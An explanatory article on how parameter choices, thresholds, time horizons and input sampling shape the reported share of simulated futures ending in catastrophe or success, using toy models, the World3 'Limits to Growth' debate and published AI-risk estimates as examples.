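# How assumptions drive the share of simulated futures that end in catastrophe or success

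## What a share of simulated runs measures

A scenario model is a set of rules that turns assumed inputs into a simulated future with an outcome such as extinction, collapse or lasting prosperity. Researchers use scenario models to study the fall of societies, the loss of animal species and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They run the model thousands or millions of times, with new random events each time, and count how many runs end in each outcome. If 1,200 out of 10,000 runs end in extinction, the headline is usually "a 12% chance of extinction". The meaning of that figure depends on how the modeller chose the inputs, and the figure often measures something narrower than the chance that extinction will happen.

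### A model with two endings

Suppose a society has a resilience score that starts at 10. Each simulated year, the score has a 55% chance of rising by one point and a 45% chance of falling by one point. At 0 the society is extinct, and at 20 it is permanently secure. A run is one simulated future, from the starting score until the score reaches 0 or 20. An outcome's share of runs is the fraction that end in that outcome.

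Parameters are the numbers the modeller sets before a run, such as the 55%. The scores of 0 and 20 are thresholds, values of a simulated quantity at which the modeller counts an outcome as reached. In other models, a threshold may instead change how the simulated society behaves. Both endings are absorbing states, which a run cannot leave, so reaching one ends the run. The stopping rule is the condition that ends a run, and it usually includes a time limit. The last simulated date is the horizon, and a run that gets there without any of the named outcomes is undecided. With a horizon of 1,000 years, almost no run of this model stays undecided, since the average run ends in about 76 years. Drift is the average yearly change, here a gain of a tenth of a point, and volatility is the size of the random yearly variation, here about one point.

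This example is small enough to solve without a computer. It is the gambler's ruin problem, and the chance of reaching 0 before 20 is 1/(1 + (0.55/0.45)^10), or 11.9%. A correct simulation with enough runs will give a result close to that. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) recommends this kind of check, in which the programmer includes a case with known properties and sees whether the code reproduces them. Larger scenario models rarely have an exact solution, but simplified versions of them often do.

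### Three meanings of 12%

About 12% of simulated societies with exactly these odds die out. That share follows from the model's rules and fixed inputs. The runs provide no evidence on whether any real society has a 55% chance of a good year, or whether a single score can represent its resilience.

Most modellers do not know the right inputs, a problem called parameter uncertainty. The common way to handle it is to give each input a range, draw a value from that range for every run, and count outcomes over all the runs. The resulting share is an average over the modeller's range of inputs. Suppose a modeller thinks the chance of a good year is equally likely to be 50%, 55% or 60%. Extinction follows in 50% of runs at the lowest value, 11.9% at the middle one and 1.7% at the highest, for an average of 21%. That is nearly double the share from using 55% alone, because extinction is 38 points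 more common at 50% than at 55%, but only 10 points less common at 60%.

An average of this sort can be 12% because every plausible input gives about 12%, or because extinction is certain under 12% of the drawn inputs and impossible under the rest. In the second case, the figure measures only the modeller's doubt about which inputs are right. Bates faced the same problem in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest. Bates's best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but the essay warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty in the inputs spans several orders of magnitude. Bates preferred to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

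The ranges often come from a person's beliefs. *Monte Carlo analysis*, on a website for a model of how fast AI might automate the economy, gives a figure of 89% for full automation before 2100. That figure results from "sampling the parameters according to Tom Davidson's beliefs". The site's menu also offers an "aggressive" version of the analysis. The calculation measures computing needs in terms of 2022 algorithms and is too old to serve as a forecast, but the source of its inputs is labeled more plainly than in most models. The 12.8% figure for loss of human control in *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also depends on sampled inputs.

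A percentage can also be someone's own judgement rather than the result of a simulation. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems act as people intend, agreed with him in a post on X and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, reported this as Hubinger's personal view and not as an official Anthropic probability. But the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and shortens the period to "this decade", although the article itself gives only Hubinger's number and his ten-year period. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also supported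 the warning, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes no percentage from him.

Hubinger's post lists no inputs or rules, so nobody can change an assumption and see how the 10% changes. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but argues that it is reckless to ignore people who see AI models before the public does. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects that stating a probability implies expertise that no field has earned for this event. Both points are fair, because a judgement can draw on evidence that no simulation contains but gives outsiders very little to check.

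Judgements also differ widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) revisits a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Because of how the question was defined, the survey's 5% and Hubinger's figure do not refer to the same event. A simulated share also depends on its time horizon and on how outcomes are labelled. When Kauk put the question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of answers fell in a much narrower range, from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks it unlikely that these are independent judgements, since the models probably repeat the same published estimates. A narrow spread can come from a shared source as easily as from knowledge, and simulations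 can produce one in a different way.

### Monte Carlo error

If a modeller repeats 10,000 runs with different random numbers, the share comes out slightly different. Monte Carlo error is the error in a share that comes only from using a finite number of runs. For a true share p and N independent runs, its usual size (the standard error) is

√( p(1 − p) / N ).

Each run counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the true share. Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, and the square root of the result is the standard error, in the same units as the share. In about 95% of repetitions, the simulated share falls within two standard errors of the true share.

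| Number of runs | Error at p = 12% | Error at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.32 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 points | 0.05 points |

The error is largest when the true share is 50%, so a cautious modeller chooses the number of runs for that case. Huang, Pawel and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated medical studies in *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* and found that they needed at least 10,000 runs to keep the error to half a percentage point. Too few runs can mislead people. In an example from *How to check a simulation study*, a sound statistical method appears to be biased by −0.094 after 100 repetitions. The standard error was 0.049, so chance alone could account for the result, and the recommended remedy is about 1,000 repetitions.

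Independence is the condition modellers most easily break. Morris, White and Crowther advise setting the seed, the number from which a computer starts its random sequence, only once, because careless resetting can make separate runs share random numbers. Reusing sampled inputs also breaks independence. The formula holds if every run draws its own inputs, but a modeller who draws 100 sets of inputs and simulates each 10,000 times has a million runs and only 100 draws of the inputs. In the example with chances of 50%, 55% and 60%, the error of the average would then be about 2 points, but the formula with N at a million gives 0.04 points.

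More runs reduce only Monte Carlo error. If two modellers each simulate the ten-point society a million times, one with a 55% chance of a good year and the other with 54%, the first finds that 11.9% of runs end in catastrophe and the second finds 16.8%. Each result is correct for its input to within about a tenth of a percentage point. After a billion runs, the results would still be about five points apart because the modellers disagree about an input. More runs also don't reduce structural uncertainty, which means not knowing which equations, pathways or outcomes the model should contain. For example, a society that reaches 20 might be able to fall again, but runs under a rule that forbids this can't show whether it would.

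The self-published project AI 2050 is one example of a genre that relies heavily on the number of runs to persuade readers. Its web book, *AI Futures* (2024), still has placeholders for the author and institution names, and it advertises 1.3 billion simulated futures. The model consists of six two-way questions, such as whether AI becomes generally intelligent and whether democracy survives. Each of the 64 combinations of answers is simulated for 26 years, with 5,000 random draws a year and four settings for how strongly the answers affect one another. *Research Design* multiplies 64, 26, 5,000 and 4 and gives the result as 1,331,478,896, but the product is 33,280,000. *Monte Carlo Results* reports a computing time of 21.2 seconds and a forecast that becomes more certain for later years: the share for the most favoured future is 38% ±12% in 2025 and 42% ±1% in 2050. Monte Carlo error cannot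 explain the narrowing, because every year gets the same 5,000 draws. *AI Futures* attributes it to paths that "lock in". If so, the narrowing was built into the model's rules, and a reader cannot trace how, because the code outline in *Computational Details* leaves the central function empty. Another billion draws would make the ±1% more exact but would not make 2050 easier to predict.

### Illustrative and predictive models

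Whether any of this is a fault depends partly on what the model is for. An illustrative model shows how a mechanism works, or gives planners a situation to think through. The ten-point society is a toy model, a scenario model kept very simple for that purpose and not fitted or tested for prediction. It shows that a society with favourable odds every year can still die out, but its 12% is not an estimate for any real country. Scenarios can be useful without percentages, because even an unlikely future can be worth preparing for. British officials have used the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* to stress-test policies, and *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, chose its five scenarios partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points".

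A predictive model has to meet a harder standard. Its builders estimate the parameters from observations, then compare the forecasts with events they didn't use for the estimates. Testing a predicted share takes more than one event. If a model gives many separate populations a 12% risk of extinction, roughly 12 in 100 of them should die out, and a large departure from that is evidence against the model. Researchers can't make this comparison for human extinction. They can still test parts of a model of it, such as an assumed growth rate or a forecast of a smaller and more frequent event, but the final step to extinction would remain untested even if the model passed.

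It is easy to mistake tests of the software for tests of the forecast. The validation list in *Monte Carlo Results* includes checks that probabilities sum to one, that none are negative and that results are reproducible. The ten-point society would pass all three. A paper's stated purpose can also shift. *AI Futures* says that its study "doesn't predict the future", but elsewhere advises readers to plan for its most likely outcome. Once someone uses the share as a forecast, it needs the same evidence as any other forecast, even if the paper includes a disclaimer.

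The checks on a share can follow the order in which a modeller makes the choices, starting with the growth rates and thresholds. The next checks cover when a run stops and how its outcome counts, then where the input ranges come from and how the modeller combines them. One-at-a-time analysis, which changes a single input while all others stay at their base values, can miss effects that appear only when several inputs move. A global sensitivity analysis therefore follows, varying all inputs together over their whole ranges and attributing the variation in the result to them. The modeller then changes the structure of the model itself and makes a comparison with forecasts for animal populations, where biologists can observe real extinctions. The last check is to decide what the share supports, including whether one may read it as a probability, which is disputed.

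## Vary the growth rates and thresholds

In the ten-point society, lowering the chance of a good year by one percentage point raised the share of futures ending in extinction by about five percentage points. A change of that size hardly matters in some models but reverses the main result in others. A model with two adjustable thresholds is enough to show why, and the share of its futures that end in each outcome can be calculated with an exact formula.

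### A safety margin between two thresholds

The score in this model is a safety margin that starts at 0 and can take any value. It could stand for a society's food reserves, measured from today's level. Its yearly drift is m and its volatility is s. A run is good if the margin reaches +a before −b, and catastrophic if it reaches −b first. If a and b are both 1 and chance plays no part, a drift of 1% a year moves the margin a hundredth of the way to the good threshold each year.

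The share of good runs follows from a quantity whose average never changes. Let X be the margin and take e^(−kX), where k is a constant. Drift lowers the average of this quantity at a rate of km a year. Random variation raises it at a rate of k²s²/2, because the exponential curve bends upward and gains more from a swing one way than it loses from an equal swing the other way. The two effects cancel when k = 2m/s². The quantity equals 1 at the start, where X is 0, so its average must still be 1 when all the runs have ended. By then a share P of the runs sits at +a and the rest at −b:

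P e^(−ka) + (1 − P) e^(kb) = 1

Solving for P gives the good share:

P = (e^(kb) − 1) / (e^(kb) − e^(−ka)), with k = 2m/s²

Without drift, k is 0 and the formula gives 0/0. The average of the margin itself then stays at 0, so Pa = (1 − P)b and the good share is b/(a + b).

All shares for this model, including those below, are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published study. Both thresholds are at a distance of 1.

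| Drift per year | Good share, volatility 0.2 | Good share, volatility 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | 27% | 2% |
| −1% | 38% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1% | 62% | 88% |
| +2% | 73% | 98% |
| +5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| +10% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Two modellers might disagree only about whether conditions improve or worsen by 1% a year. At the higher volatility, the one who assumes improvement would report that 62% of runs end well, and the other would report 38%. At the lower volatility, they would report 88% and 12%. The 88% case is a smaller-scale version of the ten-point society, so 12% of its runs also end in catastrophe.

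With the thresholds fixed, the good share depends only on the drift divided by the square of the volatility, so doubling the volatility cancels a fourfold rise in drift. At a drift of +1%, raising the volatility from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the good share from 88% to 53%. At a drift of −1%, the same change raises it from 12% to 47%, because a declining society needs a run of luck to reach the good threshold, and bigger swings make one more likely. Modellers who debate growth rates but copy the volatility from an older paper may be neglecting the more important assumption.

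In many simulations, changing the growth rate also changes volatility. Stevenson (2021), in *Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies*, simulated identical agents that search for food on a grid, and varied how often an agent with enough food and space reproduces. At a chance of 1 in 85 per cycle, the population settled near a steady level. At 1 in 10, with no cost of giving birth, the average population was lower, and the population's fluctuations grew roughly tenfold once agents could see and move farther. In such a model, a higher growth rate could raise or lower the chance of survival, because it also increases volatility.

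The formula assumes that every run continues until it reaches a threshold, whereas a time limit would leave some runs undecided. It also holds the drift constant, unlike models with growth curves that reach infinity at a finite date. A program that checks the margin once a year will give slightly different results from the formula, because the margin can jump past a threshold between checks. This has about the same effect as moving both thresholds outward by 0.58 times the volatility. With a drift of +1% and a volatility of 0.2, such a program gives a good share of about 64%, compared with 62% from the formula.

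### Why shares move most near a balance point

A balance point is a set of inputs at which both endings are equally likely. In the table it lies at zero drift, because the two thresholds are equally far from the starting point. Near the balance point, many runs wander for a long time before they end, and a small change in drift changes the outcome of a good number of them. The same change affects few runs far from the balance point, where nearly all of them end the same way.

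With both thresholds at 1, the odds of a good ending against a catastrophe are e^k to 1. At a volatility of 0.2, each extra point of drift multiplies those odds by 1.65. If the odds start even, one extra point raises the good share from 50% to 62%. If they start at 148 to 1, one extra point raises them to 245 to 1, but the good share rises only from 99.3% to 99.6%.

Some simulated shares are therefore robust even when the inputs are poorly known. A modeller who knows only that the drift is between 8% and 12% can still report that between 98.2% and 99.8% of futures are good. But the share of catastrophes ranges from 0.25% to 1.8%, a sevenfold difference. If the catastrophe is extinction, a decision may depend more on that ratio than on the difference in percentage points, and by that measure the result isn't robust.

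Data often can't show which side of the balance point a society is on. If the drift is constant, estimating it from T years of records gives a standard error of s/√T, where s is the volatility. At a volatility of 0.2, a century of records leaves an error of 2 percentage points a year. If the estimate is zero, the true drift could easily be −2% or +2%, and the good share 27% or 73%. Recording the margin every month wouldn't help, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values. Cutting the error to half a point would take 1,600 years of records. A modeller can quickly check for this problem by finding the drift at which the share crosses 50% and seeing whether the evidence rules it out. If it doesn't, the modeller should expect to report a wide range.

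### Moving a threshold

Changing a threshold can matter as much as changing a growth rate, but it is easier to overlook because a threshold is partly a definition. Two modellers who agree about how a society behaves each year can still disagree about how much progress counts as lasting security. In the next table, only the good threshold changes, while the catastrophe threshold stays at 1 and the volatility at 0.2.

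| Distance to the good threshold | Drift −2% | Drift 0 | Drift +2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 81% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 17% | 63% |

With zero drift, moving the good threshold from 0.5 to 2 halves the good share, from 67% to 33%, and a high enough threshold can push it arbitrarily close to zero. With a drift of +2%, raising the threshold soon makes little difference. A society that has climbed to 2 rarely falls to −1, so the good share never drops below 63%, however high the threshold is. The threshold matters most for a declining society, whose good share falls from 49% to 0.4% over the same four rows.

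Moving the catastrophe threshold further away has the opposite effect. At a drift of +2%, with the good threshold at 1, moving the catastrophe threshold from 1 to 2 raises the good share from 73% to 91%. The thresholds also determine the drift at which the two outcomes are equally likely. If the good threshold is twice as far away as the catastrophe threshold, that drift is about +1% a year, so showing that zero drift is implausible may not be enough to show that success is more likely than catastrophe.

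Real thresholds are seldom fixed. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) presents a toy model of the planet's resources and waste, and its limitations section warns against reading the model as a calibrated prediction of collapse. It adds that real thresholds may be uncertain, delayed or dependent on the path that led to them, and that a war or a volcanic eruption could shift them suddenly. Modellers should at least run their model with two or three defensible thresholds and report the resulting shares of catastrophe and success side by side.

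### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The longest public argument over a model's sensitivity to its inputs began with *The Limits to Growth*, a book sponsored by the Club of Rome, an informal international network. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Dennis Meadows built the book's computer model, World3, from an earlier design by the engineer Jay Forrester. Hecox writes in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the book was launched at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972 and that the popular press concentrated on predictions of world collapse.

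World3 simulates the whole world from 1900 to 2100 in five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) describes a line-by-line translation of the program, which has about 150 equations. Twelve of them track stocks, such as people or factories. A stock's new level is its old level plus what flowed in, minus what flowed out. Another 21 equations set the flows, and the rest pass information between them. The equations contain more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, which the builders had to take from real-world evidence.

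Some important choices are hard to see from outside the model. World3 calculates life expectancy by multiplying the effects of health services, food, pollution and crowding, then keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. If it added the effects, a complete loss of health services would reduce life expectancy much less than it would under multiplication without those limits. The limits are thresholds too, although reaching one doesn't end the run.

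In the standard run, which uses the default values, non-renewable resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population then fall steeply. Doubling the initial resources lets industry grow larger, but pollution then ends growth a few decades later. Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann (1982), in *Groping in the dark*, trace this pattern, called overshoot and collapse, to three assumptions: population and capital grow exponentially until something physical stops them, the environment has limits, and warnings about those limits arrive late. The warnings are late because pollution takes time to spread, populations take time to age, and people take time to notice and respond. Growth therefore continues past the level that the environment can support, and the overshoot damages the resource base, so the world can then support fewer people than before.

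A collapse in World3 is a sharp decline. Herrington (2022) explains that it would leave later generations much worse off than earlier ones but would not end humankind. A count of such collapses therefore can't be compared with a share of runs that end in extinction.

World3 also has no random events, so a given set of inputs leads to collapse in either all runs or none. Similarly, when the safety-margin model's volatility is zero, the good share is 100% for any positive drift and 0% for any negative drift. Either model gives an intermediate share only when a modeller samples the inputs. If the modeller draws the safety-margin model's drift evenly from a range, the good share equals the fraction of that range above zero, which is 75% for −1% to +3% and 50% for −2% to +2%.

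### Small changes that avert the collapse

Critics tested World3's inputs almost at once. A University of Sussex group reran the models under other assumptions, and *American Scientist* judged its rebuttal the most carefully argued. *Models of doom* (Cole, Freeman and colleagues, 1973) contains the group's critique and a reply from the *Limits* team.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) report in *Recalibration of limits to growth* that critics, economists in particular, repeatedly accused the *The Limits to Growth* team of underestimating people's ability to invent their way out of scarcity. The team had tested new technologies in two forms, which can describe the same invention. In one, an improvement such as recycling appears immediately and at no cost. In the other, development starts only when the need becomes serious, and it costs money and takes time. Meadows and colleagues describe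 a "striking difference" between the two, with much better outcomes when technology is free and immediate. They add that the 1972 book used the free and immediate form, so its technology scenarios were already generous to the optimists.

Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) found that changing three parameters of the Limits to Growth model by 10% each in 1975 averts the population collapse. Critics have quoted this result more often than any other. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) cites it and reproduces combinations from the study that change the capital required per unit of yearly output, the share of industrial output that people consume, and the average lifetime of industrial capital.

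The share of output consumed, the capital needed per unit of output and the lifetime of capital all affect how fast capital grows. Because growth is the difference between investment and wear, small changes in these assumptions can cause much larger percentage changes in the growth rate. Suppose an invented economy consumes 70% of its output, invests the other 30%, needs 3 units of capital for each unit of yearly output, and replaces its capital every 20 years. Investment adds 10% to the capital each year and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 5%. If each assumption changes by 10%, with consumption rising to 77%, the capital requirement rising to 3.3 and the lifetime falling to 18 years, growth drops to 1.4%. Shifting all three by 10% in the opposite direction raises growth to 9.2%. After 30 years, capital has grown by a factor of 1.5 in the slow version, 4.3 in the original and 14 in the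 fast one. World3 has more uses for output than this economy, but its capital growth is also investment minus wear.

The *Limits* team had formed a different impression after running its own tests. According to Heath and colleagues, the published scenarios kept the general shape of the standard run unless the team made drastic changes, such as limiting families to two children and limiting investment to replacing worn-out capital. Both sides had changed inputs by hand, so neither could say how common the exceptions were.

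Heath and colleagues answered that question by sampling. They estimated the uncertainty of each World3 input from the data that the original team had used, then ran the model a million times with new inputs drawn each time. Where there was too little data, they assigned standard deviations that they call "essentially arbitrary". These were 15 to 20% of the input's value if it rested on intuition or a single source, and 5 to 10% if it had three or more sources.

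By 2030, the middle 90% of simulated populations spanned 3.76 billion people, a wide range for a model whose standard run peaks at about 7 billion. But more than 95% of runs produced trend lines with nearly the same shape. Of the 100 population paths the paper plots, two rise slowly throughout, with no sudden fall. The paper concludes that a favourable future without a change of policy is possible in World3 but improbable.

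This is compatible with the 1976 result. Suppose avoiding collapse requires three inputs to differ from their default values by at least 10%, each in the helpful direction. If each has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%, a given input does so in 16% of runs, and all three do so in 0.4%. With standard deviations of 20%, the figures are 31% and 3%. Other combinations can also prevent collapse, so these figures don't estimate how often World3 ends well. They do explain how a small joint change can prevent collapse even though few random draws include it. The result also depends on Heath and colleagues' assumption that the inputs vary independently, because errors that tend to occur together would make a joint change more common.

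The 95% figure is weak evidence about the real world because, as Heath and colleagues point out, World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes a collapse nearly certain. In the runs, people also keep behaving as they did in the first half of the 20th century.

Researchers still disagree about whether it matters more that a model with thousands of parameters can't support long-term predictions, or that most of its runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) presents both positions. In *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021) argue that early studies, particularly Vermeulen and de Jongh's, drew some incorrect conclusions because they assessed the inputs too generically. The 2021 conference abstract describes a full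 sensitivity analysis but gives no corrected figure for how easily the collapse disappears.

World3 still collapses when its resources are doubled, but a 10% change to three industrial inputs prevents the collapse. In the terms of the safety-margin model, World3's distance from a balance point can depend on which assumptions are changed, so a modeller who had tested only the resources would have called the result robust.

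### Patterns of behaviour or forecasts

The *Limits* team responded to such criticism by saying it had never made forecasts. Meadows and colleagues write that the builders of World3 were trained to ask "qualitative, conditional, and imprecise policy questions". On this view, the finding is the general pattern of overshoot and collapse under continued growth, and the exact year of a peak is unimportant.

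That reply works well against complaints about dates and quantities. A change of inputs that moves the peak by ten years doesn't change the pattern, which also holds in most of the million runs. The reply works less well against Vermeulen and de Jongh, whose small changes removed the collapse itself. If the claim is about the pattern, then a 10% error that alters the pattern counts against it. To argue that those particular errors were unlikely, the team would have needed evidence about the inputs, not just a description of the model's purpose.

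The book's own language also weakened the defence, because it made a conditional forecast. American Scientist quotes its warning that, on present trends, the limits to growth "will be reached sometime in the next one hundred years". Forrester went further in the 1970s and recommended to a congressional committee that governments curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was for such purposes. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) blames both World3's builders, for presenting an illustrative model as if it were predictive, and its critics, for attacking it on the same terms. The chapter also cites the 1976 study's finding that the team had to tune some very sensitive parameters to get the published results.

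Dennis Meadows has since used the stronger reading himself. "Generally speaking, our forecasts were borne out," he says in the Great Transition Initiative's *Growing Growing Gone*. In Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon*, he says collapse is already happening and the model's sustainable paths are out of reach. He may be right, but anyone who credits the model for predictions that seem right should also count the ones that seem wrong against it.

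### Fitting World3 to newer data

If small input errors can change the outcome, it makes sense to re-estimate the inputs from better data. Nebel and colleagues did this with the 2005 version of World3. They used a computer search to adjust 35 parameters and compared the simulation with about 50 years of data on eight quantities, including population, food, industrial output and carbon dioxide, which stood in for pollution. The search tried a range of values for one parameter at a time, kept the value that reduced the total error most, and repeated this until the improvement levelled off.

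Total error fell 18%, from 0.3318 in the standard run to 0.2719. The recalibrated world still overshoots and collapses, and resource depletion is still the cause. Most peaks are higher and come a few years later, but the pollution peak comes about 50 years later. None of the alternative searches, which used other data weights or other starting values for resources, removed the collapse.

This is evidence that the collapse still occurs with a better overall fit, but the fit became worse for food, resources and human welfare, where the error doubled from 0.089 to 0.178. Some of the new inputs are also hard to believe. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110, and the time to develop land for cities and industry fell from 10 years to about six months. The share of the working-age population in the labour force was 1.02, which means more workers than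 people of working age. A search that minimises error will use such values unless someone sets limits on the inputs. The values suggest that some parameters are compensating for faults elsewhere in the equations.

The paper places the collapse between 2024 and 2030 but warns readers not to rely on the timing of the peak. The collapse depends on resources and pollution, the two sectors that are hardest to compare with data. Different starting points for the search led to different sets of inputs with similar total errors, so data from the past half-century don't identify a single correct set.

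Researchers disagree about which of the original scenarios the world has followed. Nebel and colleagues found that the standard run fit the data slightly better than the scenario with doubled resources, with errors of 0.3318 and 0.3474 respectively. They report that Herrington, in *Update to Limits to Growth*, found the best matches in the doubled-resources scenario and in another that assumes sweeping technical progress. In that second scenario, population levels off and the steep declines come only near 2100. *A New Calculation of Global Trends* (Warm, 2026) is a newer recalculation, published as a guest post on a blog without peer review. Its introduction warns readers not to treat it as prophecy.

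The scenarios are hard to tell apart because nearly all the data come from decades of growth. Heath and colleagues point out that a simple exponential curve fitted to the same records would also match the history of population and industry. The scenarios differ in how growth ends, and Nebel and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the simulation after that point. People would reorganise their economies during a collapse, but World3 keeps the relationships between its variables fixed.

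## Check when a run stops and how its outcome is counted

In the safety-margin model, every run continued until the margin reached a good or a catastrophic threshold, but most published simulations stop at a fixed date. Their builders have to choose how long to simulate, which endings are permanent, how to count undecided runs, and what counts as "extinction", "collapse" or "utopia". Any of these choices can change the reported share of catastrophes or successes without changing how the simulated world behaves.

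### Four ways to count the same risk

Suppose a world has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a 2% chance of reaching a lasting good outcome. Constant yearly chances like these are called hazard rates. Let c be the catastrophe rate and g the rate of good outcomes, and let both endings be absorbing. After T years, a fraction e^(−(c+g)T) of runs is still undecided. The rest divide between the two endings in proportion to the rates, so the share of catastrophes is

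c/(c + g) × (1 − e^(−(c+g)T))

For a horizon of 30 years, e^(−0.9) is 0.41, so 41% of runs are undecided. A third of the rest (20% of all runs) end in catastrophe, and the other two thirds (40% of all runs) have good outcomes. The figures total 101% because of rounding. The formula treats the risks as acting continuously, whereas a program that draws random events once a year would leave 40% of runs undecided.

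A modeller could report that 20% of all runs end in catastrophe, or that 33% of decided runs do. If the modeller counts undecided runs as failures, the failure share is 60%. The last column of the table uses a different model rule, under which the danger continues after a run reaches the good outcome.

| Horizon | Catastrophes, of all runs | Catastrophes, of decided runs | Failures, including undecided runs | Catastrophes if the danger never ends |
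|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9% | 33% | 83% | 10% |
| 30 years | 20% | 33% | 60% | 26% |
| 100 years | 32% | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| No limit | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

With a longer horizon, the share of runs that end in catastrophe rises, but the failure share, which also includes undecided runs, falls. Two studies of the same world could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a longer future looks more dangerous. Counting undecided runs as failures makes sense if the question is whether something good will happen by a deadline. The 60% is then the chance of missing the deadline, and only a third of the runs that miss it end in catastrophe.

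The share of decided runs that end in catastrophe stays at 33% only because the two rates keep the same ratio. Good outcomes may take longer to arrive than catastrophes. If the good outcome is impossible for the first 20 years and the rates are otherwise unchanged, 64% of the runs decided by year 30 are catastrophes. With no time limit, the share is 45%. Leaving out undecided runs overstates the share of whichever ending tends to come sooner, so a modeller should report the catastrophe, good and undecided shares together, at several dates.

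### Whether a good outcome is permanent

If the danger never ends, the share of runs that end in catastrophe is 1 − e^(−cT), which approaches 100% as the run length T grows, for any rate c above zero. The same happens in more detailed models. *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae* finds that a population will eventually go extinct if its carrying capacity, the number of individuals its environment can support, is finite. A model with no time limit and no safe ending will give 100% whether the typical wait for catastrophe is a decade or a million years.

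A good outcome could also reduce the danger without ending it. Suppose it cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. After 30 years, 20% of runs have ended in catastrophe, almost the same as if the good outcome had brought permanent safety. The share is 36% after 100 years, compared with 32% under permanent safety, and 75% after 1,000 years, compared with 33%. A 30-year simulation therefore can't show whether the remaining risk matters, even though that risk may largely determine the long-term result.

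A modeller who reports a share of utopias has to say how long a utopia must last. In one simulated world with no time limit, 67% of runs reach utopia before a catastrophe. If the yearly risk of catastrophe then stays at 1%, only 40% of all runs reach utopia and survive another 50 years, and none survive forever.

Reporting a rate is one way to compare models with different horizons. *A comparison of population viability measures*, a study of simulated animal populations, plots −ln(1 − P) against time, where P is the share extinct so far. It takes the average time to extinction from the slope of the later part of the line. When the 1% danger never ends, the slope is 0.01 a year at every horizon, which gives an average wait of 100 years. The method works only if the risk settles to a constant level, so it would mislead if the danger kept falling.

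### The effect of the horizon on a single threshold

In the safety-margin model, the yearly risk isn't constant, because a society that has built up a large margin is safer than one near the threshold. Remove the good threshold and keep only a catastrophe threshold at a distance b below the starting point. With drift m and volatility s, the share of runs that reach catastrophe within T years is

F(T) = Φ( (−b − mT) / (s√T) ) + e^(−2mb/s²) × Φ( (−b + mT) / (s√T) )

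This first-passage formula gives the chance of reaching a level for the first time by a given date. Φ(z) is the chance that a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z.

If nothing stopped the runs, the margin after T years would have a bell-shaped distribution with mean mT and standard deviation s√T. The first term is the share of runs that would be below the threshold in year T. The second is the share that would have crossed it earlier but recovered by then. Without drift, a run that has just touched the threshold is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the two terms are equal. The exponential factor and the changed sign of mT adjust the second term for drift.

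With a distance of 1, a drift of 1% and a volatility of 0.2, mT is 1 and s√T is 2 at 100 years. The first term is Φ(−1), or 0.159. The second is e^(−0.5) × Φ(0), which is 0.607 × 0.5, or 0.303. The total is 46%. The table gives the result for other horizons and drifts.

| Horizon | Drift −1% | Drift 0 | Drift +1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 33% | 26% | 20% |
| 50 years | 60% | 48% | 36% |
| 100 years | 76% | 62% | 46% |
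| 500 years | 96% | 82% | 58% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 61% |

A short horizon understates the importance of the assumed drift. The results for an improving society and a declining one differ by 13 percentage points when runs stop at 20 years, and by 39 when there is no time limit.

Each figure in the +1% column is 61% of the corresponding figure in the −1% column. *First-Passage Duality* (2018) explains that, among the runs that ever reach the threshold, waiting times have the same distribution whether the drift is towards the threshold or away from it at the same speed. The average wait is the distance to the threshold divided by the speed of the drift, which is 100 years here, whatever the volatility. Half of these runs reach the threshold within about 35 years, but a few take so long that they raise the average. A simulation of the improving society that stops after a century will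 therefore record only about three quarters of the catastrophes that would eventually occur.

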